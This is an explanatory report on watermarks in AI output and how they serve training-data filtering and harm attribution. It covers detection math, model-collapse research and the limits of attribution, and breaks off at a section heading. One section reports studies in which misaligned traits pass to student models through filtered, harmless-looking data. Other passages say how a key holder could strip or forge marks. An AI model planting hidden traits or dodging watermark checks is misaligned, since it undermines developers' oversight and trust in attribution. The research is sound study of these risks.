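# Using one watermark both to filter AI-generated content out of training data and to attribute harm

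## How watermarks work and what the two uses ask of them

A watermark is a pattern that a provider hides in the text, images or sound its generative AI model produces. People do not notice the pattern, but a detector can find it with the right key, a secret number that determines the pattern. Google has marked text from its chatbot Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic marks all text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026. Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring providers to mark their output so that machines can detect it on that date, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

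People expect such a mark to do two jobs. The first is filtering training data. A developer who collects text or images to train a new model wants to find the AI-generated part in order to remove it, label it or give it less weight. The second is attribution, which means tracing content to the provider, model or account that produced it. Each of these attributions is a separate claim, because people can be certain that a text came from a given company's model without knowing which customer asked for it.

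The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), Italian papermakers of the thirteenth century worked wire into their moulds so that each sheet showed the maker's sign when held to the light. Digital watermarks followed in the early 1990s. They served for attribution before generative AI, when Hollywood studios used them to trace a leaked film to a particular copy, and so to the person or firm that had received it.

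### Where the two uses came from

Filtering began in machine translation. By 2011, translation systems learned partly from automatically collected pairs of web pages in two languages, and free tools such as Google Translate were adding many such pairs to the web. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) searched the source code of the collected pages for translation plug-ins. They found plug-ins on the pages that supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog–English material, 44.5% of the Hindi–English and 41.9% of the Galician–English, the three highest shares. A system trained on such pages would relearn its own earlier mistakes, a problem whose extreme case later researchers named model collapse.

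They proposed marking the translations as the system produced them. For each sentence, the system generated 100 candidate translations. A secret hash function turned each candidate into a fixed but random-looking string of bits, and the system preferred candidates whose strings had more 1s than 0s, as long as the loss of quality stayed small. In ordinary text, about half of the bits are 1s. The surplus of 1s adds up over a marked document and can be detected with a binomial test, the same test that can show whether a coin is biased.

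In trials on four languages, a version that hashed whole sentences found 85% of the marked material in French and over 90% in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Its false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly flags, was between 1.8% and 5.6%, and the translations lost 0.2% on BLEU, a standard automatic score of translation quality. A version that hashed short phrases, so that the mark would survive small edits, found 77% of the marked material in French, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. Error rates like these are acceptable when a false positive only makes a developer discard a good web page, but they are too high to justify accusing a person. The method also recognised only the operator's own output, so it could keep Google from training on its own system's mistakes but not on those of other systems.

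Concern about harm came with large language models. In late 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a watermark for the company's GPT models in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Most misuse he could think of, from plagiarism to mass-produced propaganda, required hiding GPT's involvement, so he reasoned that a watermark would make most misuse harder. In January 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gave both motives in its introduction. It cited election manipulation, fake news and cheating, as well as developers' need to detect synthetic text and exclude it before training. A later survey, *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), lists training-data contamination and attribution as separate reasons to watermark.

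### How a key can steer the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically 50,000 or more. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

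The random draw makes a watermark possible. Sometimes the draw hardly matters. In an example from Aaronson's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), a GPT model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". At many other points, several tokens are about equally good, and the draw determines which one appears. A watermark biases or replaces that draw. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, uses the result to seed a pseudorandom number generator, and uses the generator's numbers to favour some candidates over others. Raschka's diagram of the watermark in Claude shows the same process.

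The watermark looks like ordinary variation in wording to anyone without the key. Because the text contains the preceding tokens, someone with the key can redo the calculation at every position and check whether the favoured candidates appear more often than chance would predict. This requires neither the model nor the prompt, so detection takes little compute.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues bias sampling toward a subset of tokens. At each position, the generator randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. In the simplest version, the seed for this split depends only on the previous token. The generator then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax, and samples as usual.

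With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the model considers two words equally likely, one green and one red, it picks the green word 88% of the time. If it gives the red word 99% and the green word 1%, it still picks the red word about 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where the model has more than one plausible option. A stricter version bans red tokens outright, which ruins text because the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is on the red list.

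To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green tokens and T the number of tokens in all. A writer who knows nothing of the lists hits γT green tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. Take a passage of 400 tokens with γ = 0.5. Chance predicts 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If the passage has 240, then z = (240 − 200) / 10 = 4. Unmarked text scores that high about 3 times in 100,000.

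### Replacing the random number

Unlike the green list, which slightly changes the model's probabilities, Aaronson's method changes only the source of the randomness used to pick tokens. For each candidate token i, the model produces a probability pᵢ, and the key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose one candidate has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. If their random numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, the powers are about 0.46 and 0.35, so the likely token wins. The unlikely token would win with a number closer to 1, such as 0.95, which makes its power about 0.60.

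The method picks each token i with exactly the probability pᵢ that the model assigns it. The negative logarithm of a uniform random number follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, and dividing it by pᵢ gives an exponential distribution with rate pᵢ. The largest power corresponds to the smallest of these exponential values, and since the rates add up to 1, token i has the smallest value with probability pᵢ. So a user without the key cannot tell the output from ordinary sampling. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson later described the method as replacing some of the model's own randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function.

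The detector does not have the prompt, so it cannot compute the token probabilities, but it can recompute r for every token in the text. It sums log(1/(1 − r)) over these tokens. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text, and the increase is larger when the chosen tokens were less probable. When a token of probability p is chosen, its r averages 1/(1 + p). This is 0.5 for a token that was certain, the same as chance, and about 0.91 for a token with probability 0.1.

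The method has a drawback that shows only across multiple answers. With a fixed key, the same context always leads to the same choice, so repeated answers to one prompt are more alike than they would otherwise be.

### The SynthID-Text tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that picks each token by a knockout tournament. A hash of the key and the last four tokens gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. For a three-round tournament, the software draws 2³ = 8 candidates from the model's distribution, so a likely token may enter several times. It pairs them at random. In each pair, a token with a 1 for that round beats a token with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners then compete on their round-two values, the remaining two compete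 on their round-three values, and the overall winner becomes the next token. The published experiments mostly used 30 rounds.

A single match shows where the signal comes from. If two different tokens meet, the chance that at least one of them holds a 1 is 3/4, so the winner holds a 1 three times in four instead of half the time. If the same token has entered twice, it wins whatever its value, and the chance stays at 1/2. The expected value for the winner of a first-round match is therefore

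1/2 + (1/4)(1 − Σp²)

where Σp² is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. When the model is nearly certain, that chance is close to 1 and the round leaves almost no trace. Later rounds have less variety to work with, because the earlier ones have used it up, so each further round adds less than the one before. The detector averages the 0s and 1s over all rounds and all tokens. Unmarked text comes out near 0.5 and marked text higher.

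When each match has two competitors, every token appears with the model's original probability, averaged over the random seeds. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary. More competitors make the mark stronger but the text somewhat worse. The software skips the mark wherever a four-token context has already occurred in the same answer, because repeating the same bias can send the text into loops. In a live trial on about 20 million Gemini answers, thumbs-up rates with and without the mark differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within noise.

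### Thresholds, length and entropy

Each of these detectors returns a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which content counts as marked. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but a higher miss rate, the share of marked content that the detector fails to flag. On the z scale, a threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1 unmarked text in 100, and a threshold of 4 wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000. Google's released detector uses two thresholds and reports "uncertain" for scores between them.

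Longer passages are easier to detect because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only in proportion to √T. If the mark raises the green share from 50% to 60%, the average marked passage reaches z = 4 at 400 tokens. If the mark raises the share only to 55%, it needs 1,600 tokens. Marked passages vary around the average, so about half still fall short of z = 4 at these lengths, and a low miss rate requires more text.

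Aaronson proved a matching rule for the other method. The number of tokens needed grows as log(1/α) divided by the square of the average entropy per token, where α is the accepted error rate and entropy measures how much choice the model has at each token. Halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed, while cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it. Aaronson told the 2022 audience that, in practice, a few hundred tokens of GPT output seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

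Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how much choice the model has with spike entropy. For token probabilities pₖ and a constant m, this is the sum of pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), which is lowest when a single token has all the probability. They use it to derive a minimum for the expected number of green tokens. They tested this on about 500 news article continuations of 200 tokens each, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The calculated minimum was 142 green tokens on average, and the actual average was nearly 160. Reaching a z of 4 takes about 128. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages, including all those in the top three quarters by spike entropy. It missed passages where the model had little choice, typically because it was reciting human text it had memorised.

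The false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, but real text repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that names him forty times collects forty green tokens from one chance result. The fix is to count each repeated phrase once, or to seed the lists from a longer stretch of text, which repeats less often. Venugopal and colleagues found the same problem in 2011. When they hashed single words, common words pushed the false positive rate far from its target. When they hashed phrases of three to five words, they aimed for 5% and measured between 3.5% for Hindi and 7.5% for French. Because the formula assumes ideal text, anyone who relies on its false positive rate should check it on a large amount of real unmarked text.

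### Images and signed records

Image watermarks also use a keyed pattern and a statistical test. Some schemes add the pattern to a finished image, while others build it in during generation. Stable Signature, a method from Fernandez's thesis, fine-tunes the image generator so that every image it makes carries a signature, which leaves no separate marking step for a user to skip. A zero-bit watermark shows only that it is present, while a multi-bit watermark carries a message, or payload, such as a model version or an account number. The entropy of the content limits the length of that message. Images, audio and video can hold a useful message, but according to Zhao and colleagues, practical text watermarks typically carry no more than a few bits.

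Provenance metadata attaches a signed record to a file without changing the content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of companies and other organisations. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, software puts statements about the file's origin into a claim and signs it with the signer's credential, and together these form a manifest. A signature's validity does not depend on the content's length or entropy, but anyone who strips the manifest from the file removes the evidence too. Plain text has no natural place for a manifest. C2PA allows manifests for such formats to be stored in an external repository, and version 2.3 of the standard also has a way to write the manifest into the text as a run of invisible characters that survive copy and paste. The specification reserves this method for cases where no other embedding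 is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a program that implements it. The method also breaks the Unicode standard's rules for those characters, as the Unicode Consortium's *embedded metadata in plain text* points out. For ordinary text that people copy, trim and retype, the statistical mark is still the main option.

### A test on open models

The 98.4% figure from 2023 comes from a small, old model and a watermark that slightly distorts the text. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source release of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each of 500 open-ended prose prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it from the same random seed, and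 one without it from a different seed. The third answer shows how much two ordinary runs differ anyway, which provides a baseline for the watermark's effect. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

The watermark did no measurable harm to prose. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, fell by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. A language model compared the answers blind and rated most pairs as ties. The marked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama. In code, 61.8% of marked programs passed their tests on Gemma, against 61.4% of unmarked ones, but on Llama the pass rate was 60.7% with the mark and 63.8% without it. That drop of about three points is larger than chance would explain, and changing the seed produced nothing close to it.

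Detection was the weak part. With the threshold set to a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens on both models. At 400 tokens it found 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. On code it stayed near chance, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Between 25 and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the mark, because the model had so little choice that the key didn't change the output. Most of the programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

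At 200 tokens, the detection rate fell from 98.4% to 39%, even though the later test used a far looser threshold. Much of the gap probably comes from lower entropy and the gentler watermark. More advanced models tend to put more of the probability on a single next word, and Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. The later test also used the simplest detector, a raw average, while the official release includes a trained detector that may do better. The test covered the published method, and the settings that Google and Anthropic actually run could give different results.

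Even so, the results are discouraging for both uses. A developer willing to lose 1% of human prose would still leave in more than 40% of marked 400-token passages and nearly all of the marked code. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for an investigator, and any stricter threshold would detect fewer marked passages.

### What each use needs

A watermark that is easy to remove can still work well for filtering training data. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to keep AI-generated images out of a training set. Most people who post such images have no reason to remove the watermark, because nothing happens to them if a crawler finds it. But someone responsible for harmful content has a strong reason to remove a watermark that could be used to identify them.

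Attribution also has to withstand forgery, in which someone puts a provider's mark on content that its model did not produce. This requirement conflicts with robustness, the ability of a mark to survive changes to the content. If someone alters a few words of a harmless marked answer to make it vicious, a robust detector will still find the mark and wrongly attribute the altered answer to the model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that detection and attribution need separate algorithms, though both can use the same generation process.

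The two uses also differ in who should hold the key. Filtering works best when every developer can run the detector. But as Aaronson explained to AXRP, anyone with the key can keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it, or watermark their own text to frame the provider.

A model trained on marked text can reproduce the mark in its own output, and Fernandez reports experiments in which this happened. A developer may welcome this as a sign that marked text got past the filter, but it is a source of error for an investigator, because one company's mark may appear in the output of another company's model.

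| | Training-data filtering | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Some false positives are bearable, since each costs one document; too many misses defeat the purpose | False positives must be extremely rare, since each may accuse someone; a miss costs one lead |
| Payload | None; presence is enough | None to name a provider that has its own key; a message or separate keys to name a model or account |
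| Robustness | Must survive ordinary copying, trimming and reformatting | Must survive deliberate removal and also resist forgery |
| Access | Wide: every developer who builds a training set, at the scale of whole corpora | Narrow: a few trusted parties, with the key kept secret |
| When a model trains on the content | Inheritance is useful as a late warning that marked content got through | Inheritance is a hazard, because it can point to the wrong model |

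## Setting a filter for training data

How strict a filter should be depends on how AI-generated text affects a model trained on it. The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. The evidence for collapse is weaker than its reputation suggests, and many developers now add AI text to their training sets on purpose. So a developer may want to identify AI-generated documents without deleting them all.

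### Model collapse and its critics

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which was small. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had the model write a continuation for every 64-token block of that dataset, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. When given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

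When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare patterns disappear first. If one sentence in 1,000 uses an unusual construction and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. In that case, a model that copies the frequencies in its data will never produce the construction, and no later generation can recover it.

This experiment discarded all or most of the human text at each step, but a real developer would still have its earlier web crawls. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories kept rising when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. For a model that generates faces,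 the error still rose when output was added, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

The same researchers explain the difference with a linear model, where they can calculate the error. If data accumulate, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. If each generation replaces the data, every generation adds the same amount and the error grows without limit. The language experiments show that keeping the original data helps, but they provide little evidence about the variety of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that stood in for real data.

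Researchers who disagree about collapse often mean different things by it. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer (who also worked on the accumulation experiments), Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from a catastrophic loss of performance to any increase in error. They consider the catastrophic versions unlikely because real data stay available. They do expect models to lose some rare material, with the harm falling mostly on smaller groups of people, but they can't tell how much models will lose or how fast. They also discuss a stricter result by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which the harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. These positions are compatible because a model can keep improving and still learn more slowly than it would from clean text.

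### AI text that developers add on purpose

Developers can also benefit from training on AI text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on different data mixtures, some of which included web pages that another model had rephrased. At the larger data budgets, training on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text.

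Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from keywords and outlines, did less well. A mixture with one-third of this material overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did worse. In the textbook mixtures, Kang and colleagues see the pattern that collapse theory predicts, but they see no sign of it in the rephrased ones. They tested only one round of training, so the results don't show what happens over many generations.

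Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that a much larger share of synthetic text can improve a model. They turned web pages into tables, tutorials, question lists and maths problems, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the results. The average benchmark score was above the web-only baseline of 13.8 at every synthetic share from 10 to 90%, and peaked at 16.8 with a share of 60 to 80%. But models trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half of the mixture was web text, mainly because web text restored performance on tests of everyday reasoning.

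Variety in the generated training data mattered more than tidiness. Of 10,000 maths documents generated by Qwen 3, 7,619 opened with the same word. SmolLM2, another small model, often left its solutions unfinished, but its output varied more, and models trained on it performed better.

It is less clear whether a developer can do without human web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a wholly synthetic corpus grown from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH followed instructions without further training. The same model trained on web data gave no valid answers until it was trained further, and even then it trailed by double digits. But Niklaus and colleagues scored SYNTH at 10.0 in their comparison, well below their web baseline. Their short training runs may not suit a corpus designed to cover the whole curriculum, so the two results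 are hard to reconcile.

Large training sets now mix all these kinds of text. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic code reviews, rewritten programs and programming questions with answers. It also describes removing duplicate files and selecting permissively licensed code. Other developers use classifiers to select educational pages. None of these steps removes a document because a model wrote it, and there is little public evidence that developers filter by origin.

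All this favours labelling watermarked text over deleting it. A watermark shows that a model produced the text, but its usefulness for training depends on what the model was working from and how much human text accompanies it. A developer who stores the detector's score with each document can test several mixtures and change the share of synthetic text later, instead of fixing it by deletion before anyone has trained on the data.

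### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Keeping track of AI text also matters for safety. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait of the "teacher" model that generated its training data, even though the data have nothing to do with the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Student models also picked up misaligned behaviour from numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with sinister associations.

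Gisler and colleagues then tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects, keeping only paraphrases that another model judged faithful. Training on these paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, but had no clear effect for owls. Even paraphrases of insults to dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. Someone reading these documents would find nothing to remove, but a detector that identifies their origin could still help.

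More data can strengthen the effect. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave a teacher model an "evil" system prompt, had it generate data on unrelated tasks and filtered out open references to the trait. AI judges rated 11% of the student's answers unsafe with 10,000 training examples, and 34% with 40,000, against 2% for a control. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar transfer through filtered records of agents' actions, including in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

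The effect depends on conditions that a web crawl mostly lacks. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect rose and then fell as the add-on grew, and it vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also needed matching prompts. A student tuned with a system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% when tested without one, close to the original model's 9%.

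Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found much weaker transfer between different models than within one model. They also reduced transfer without any filtering. A training penalty that limits how far the student moves in the direction of the trait cut malicious responses from 30% to 6%.

Pretraining on a web crawl updates all the weights, using text from many models and many prompts, so these experiments give only a weak reason to remove every AI document. The question remains open, because Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset, and larger datasets might produce an effect. The danger is clearest when a developer fine-tunes a model on output from the same model. The developer usually knows this is happening, but a watermark helps when it doesn't, for instance when the output is in a public dataset or in work that a contractor did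 with a chatbot. The developer holds the key to that watermark, and fine-tuning sets are small enough for a person to check what the detector flags.

### How much a detector helps

In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) calculate how much a watermark helps in a simple version of the collapse problem. A developer wants to estimate how often each of a fixed set of outcomes occurs, like the faces of a loaded die. In each round, the developer gets n new samples, of which a share α comes from the real die and the rest come from the developer's own previous estimate.

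With n clean samples, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so Kanabar and Gastpar express every other case as an effective sample size, roughly the number of clean samples that would give the same error. If a fraction α of the n samples is real, the effective sample size is nα for a developer who knows which ones are real, but only nα² for one who doesn't. The second developer knows the old estimate, so they can subtract its contribution and divide the remainder by α to recover the real frequencies. But the division multiplies the random noise by 1/α, and therefore the variance by 1/α². If 100 of 1,000 samples are real, the batch is equivalent to 100 clean samples for the first developer and 10 for the second.

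With a watermark detector, the effective size is nα²(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the detector's results on real samples differ from its results on the whole mixture. For a detector that answers only yes or no, with false positive rate f and miss rate m, the gain works out as

1 + χ² = (1 − f)² / (α(1 − f) + (1 − α)m) + f² / (αf + (1 − α)(1 − m))

The first term covers the documents that pass the filter, and the second covers those it flags. The value of each group is its size multiplied by the square of the fraction of it that humans wrote.

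Suppose a batch of 1,000 documents contains 100 human documents and 900 watermarked AI documents, so α = 0.1. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human prose caught 59% of marked 400-token passages. At these rates, 99 human documents and 369 AI documents pass the filter. The filtered set is 21% human and worth 468 × 0.21², or about 21 clean documents, which is 2.1 times the value of the unfiltered batch.

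A lower threshold catches more AI text but wrongly flags more human documents. If human and marked scores follow two bell curves of equal width, rates of 1% and 59% put their centres about 2.55 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of human documents catches 90% of the marked text. The filter then passes 90 human documents and 90 AI documents. This half-human pile is worth 180 × 0.5² = 45 clean documents, 4.5 times as many as the unfiltered pile.

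| Human text wrongly flagged | Marked text found | Gain over no detector, at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 82% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 96% | 5.4 |
| 0% (perfect knowledge) | 100% | 10 |

Misses reduce the gain more than false positives do. A detector with no misses and 10% false positives would bring a gain of 9.0, while one with no false positives and 10% misses would bring 5.3. Misses matter more as human text gets rarer. With 41% misses, the gain can never exceed about 2.4, whereas the gain from perfect knowledge is 1/α, which has no upper limit. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that, in general, a watermark brings a large improvement only if the miss rate shrinks along with the human share.

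Under the same approximation, the gain from a single threshold peaks at about 5.6, when the detector wrongly flags between a quarter and a third of human text. A developer who keeps the scores can raise the gain to about 6.3 by giving documents less weight the higher they score, which is another argument for labels.

The best threshold also depends on how much of the corpus is human-written. If half of it is, knowing exactly which texts are human-written would double the effective sample, while the 1% filter increases it by 40% and the 10% filter by 60%. If 90% is human-written, that knowledge adds only 11%. Deleting the texts flagged by the 1% filter adds about 5%, but deleting those flagged by the 10% filter makes the effective sample about 1% smaller than with no filter.

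Estimates of the real share are rough. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of up to 74% of newly indexed web pages containing AI-generated or AI-modified content, which it describes as a projection. That figure includes pages where only part of the text came from a model. The paper also cites a roughly fourfold rise in AI text among top-ranked search results between 2023 and 2025.

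A developer can measure the marked share of their corpus from the detector's flags. The 10% filter flags 10% of unmarked documents and 90% of marked ones. If it flags 26% of all documents, the marked share is (26 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 20%. This is a lower limit on the AI share because it leaves out unmarked AI text.

The proofs determine the error only up to constant factors, so they are more useful for choosing between filters than for estimating the exact gain. The calculation also uses distributions far simpler than language. Its synthetic samples come only from the developer's own earlier estimates, while a real crawl contains the output of many companies' models, which the developer can't subtract. Because the calculation treats AI text as pure contamination, it overstates the value of removing the useful kind that Kang and colleagues tested.

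Even so, it suggests that a familiar limit on false positives is too strict for text. In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) designed an image watermark for a company that wants to keep its own output out of its next model. They accept false positives up to a limit such as 1%, which is reasonable if the detector finds nearly all marked images at that limit. If a text detector finds only 59% of marked text at the same limit, a developer whose corpus is heavily contaminated should accept more false positives.

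### When false positives matter

The calculation gives every human document the same value. Suppose that 1% of the human text is in a small language where the detector wrongly flags 60% of documents, and that it wrongly flags 9.5% of the rest. The average is still 10%, and the overall gain hardly changes, but the next model loses most of what it could have learned about that language. The filter is meant to prevent the loss of rare material that Schaeffer and colleagues expect, but here it would cause that loss.

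A keyed detector does not measure style, so plain or formulaic writing is no more likely on average to match the pattern. But repeated phrases can still cause false matches, and a standard clause that happens to match could push thousands of human-written contracts over the threshold. Error rates can also differ between languages, as they did in the 2011 translation study. So the developer should measure the error rate separately for each language and type of document, using text written before chatbots, and limit how much the filter can remove from any one group.

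For this reason, Myakala (2026), in *SynthSentry*, studied false positives on legal, clinical and source-code text, though with a detector that works without a watermark. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala found no loss of accuracy from contamination, but a risk of over-pruning once the filter removed more text than was actually synthetic. A developer can guard against this by first estimating the share of text that is watermarked and removing no more than that.

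Human text that a model has polished is a harder case. Suppose someone writes a report on a local election, asks a chatbot to improve the English and posts the result. The chatbot chose the words, so the text carries the watermark and the detector is right to flag it. But the facts came from a person. Researchers who rephrase web pages for training still have the originals, whereas the first draft of this report may exist nowhere else, so deleting the polished version could lose the information. The experiments on rephrased text suggest that such a document is good training material when mixed with enough human writing. A developer worried about hidden traits might still leave it out of fine-tuning, where the tests on faithful paraphrases found an effect. If the filter labels the document instead of deleting it, the developer can use it for pretraining and exclude it from fine-tuning.

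Deleting flagged material also gives attackers a way to sabotage training. Kerner and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to stop a company from training on large collections of natural images. If the attacker can get the company's detector to flag those images, the company will delete them. The company would limit the damage by giving flagged material less weight instead of deleting it, and by investigating any source whose flag rate suddenly jumps.

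### Text that the mark does not reach

No threshold helps much for code. With a detector as close to chance as the one Nemecek and colleagues tested, a threshold that flags 10% of human code would catch only 13 to 15% of the marked code under a normal approximation, and at α = 0.1 the effective sample would grow by at most 2%. A file's date, its repository and the results of running it are likely to be more useful than the watermark.

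Short text is difficult to detect, but a developer who accepts 10% false positives can raise the detection rate at 200 tokens from 39% to about 78%, for a gain of 2.8. Pooling texts from the same account helps more. Scoring four marked 200-token posts together doubles the distance between the bell curves, and the detector should find about 96% of such accounts with 1% false positives. This works only if the posts share an origin, because an account that mixes its owner's writing with a chatbot's will get a score in between.

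The largest gap is text with no watermark that the developer can check. It includes the output of older models, of open-weight models that people run without a watermark, and of providers that do not share their detectors. If such text makes up half of the AI text in the corpus, the gain from the 10% filter at α = 0.1 falls from 4.5 to 1.5. Even a perfect detector for the marked half would give a gain of only 1.8. Access to one more large provider's detector would then help more than any change to the threshold. But false positives add up across detectors. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 2% of human text, together they flag almost 10%.

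Shumailov and colleagues suggested that language model companies share the information needed to establish where text came from. They also expected developers who collected their data early to have an advantage, since a crawl from before chatbots were widely used contains almost no AI text and needs no detector. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading laboratories already hold such collections. Those older collections contain nothing written since, so developers need the filter most for recent text, which will also contain most of the watermarks.

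## Setting the standard of proof for attributing harm

An investigator needs far fewer false positives than a training-data filter, because a single mistake can get someone fired or questioned by the police. The investigator must also be exact about which claim the watermark supports.

### Four claims about one text

Suppose a newspaper receives an anonymous report accusing a local clinic of hiding patient deaths. The report is false, and a detector finds a provider's watermark in it. People could draw four conclusions: the provider's model helped produce the text, the model wrote it, someone used a particular account to request it, or a particular person is responsible for the harm.

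On its own, the mark can support only the first conclusion. Even for that conclusion, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". The investigator still has to rule out a chance match, a forgery, and the possibility that another company's model inherited the mark.

The second claim needs evidence about how the text was produced. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If a journalist had Claude translate the clinic report from Spanish, the translation carries the mark even though someone else made the accusation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg tells its clients that the watermark shows only that Claude "touched" a text at some point. Earlier drafts, the file's editing history or the original prompt could show who wrote what.

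The third claim requires evidence that distinguishes one account from another. Claude's mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the chat, so Anthropic couldn't identify an account from the mark alone. A provider that wants its mark to identify accounts must give each account its own key or embed an account number. Otherwise it has to rely on its logs.

Even a correctly identified account may not lead to the right person. Colleagues may share the account, a thief may have the password, or the account may belong to a company whose app passes on requests from thousands of customers. The person who asked for the clinic report may have wanted an example for a media course, and someone else may have published it as news. Login and payment records can connect an account to a person, while messages and publishing records can show who spread the report and why. The watermark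 shows none of this, and Anthropic notes that it does not change who is legally responsible for a text.

### How many flags are false

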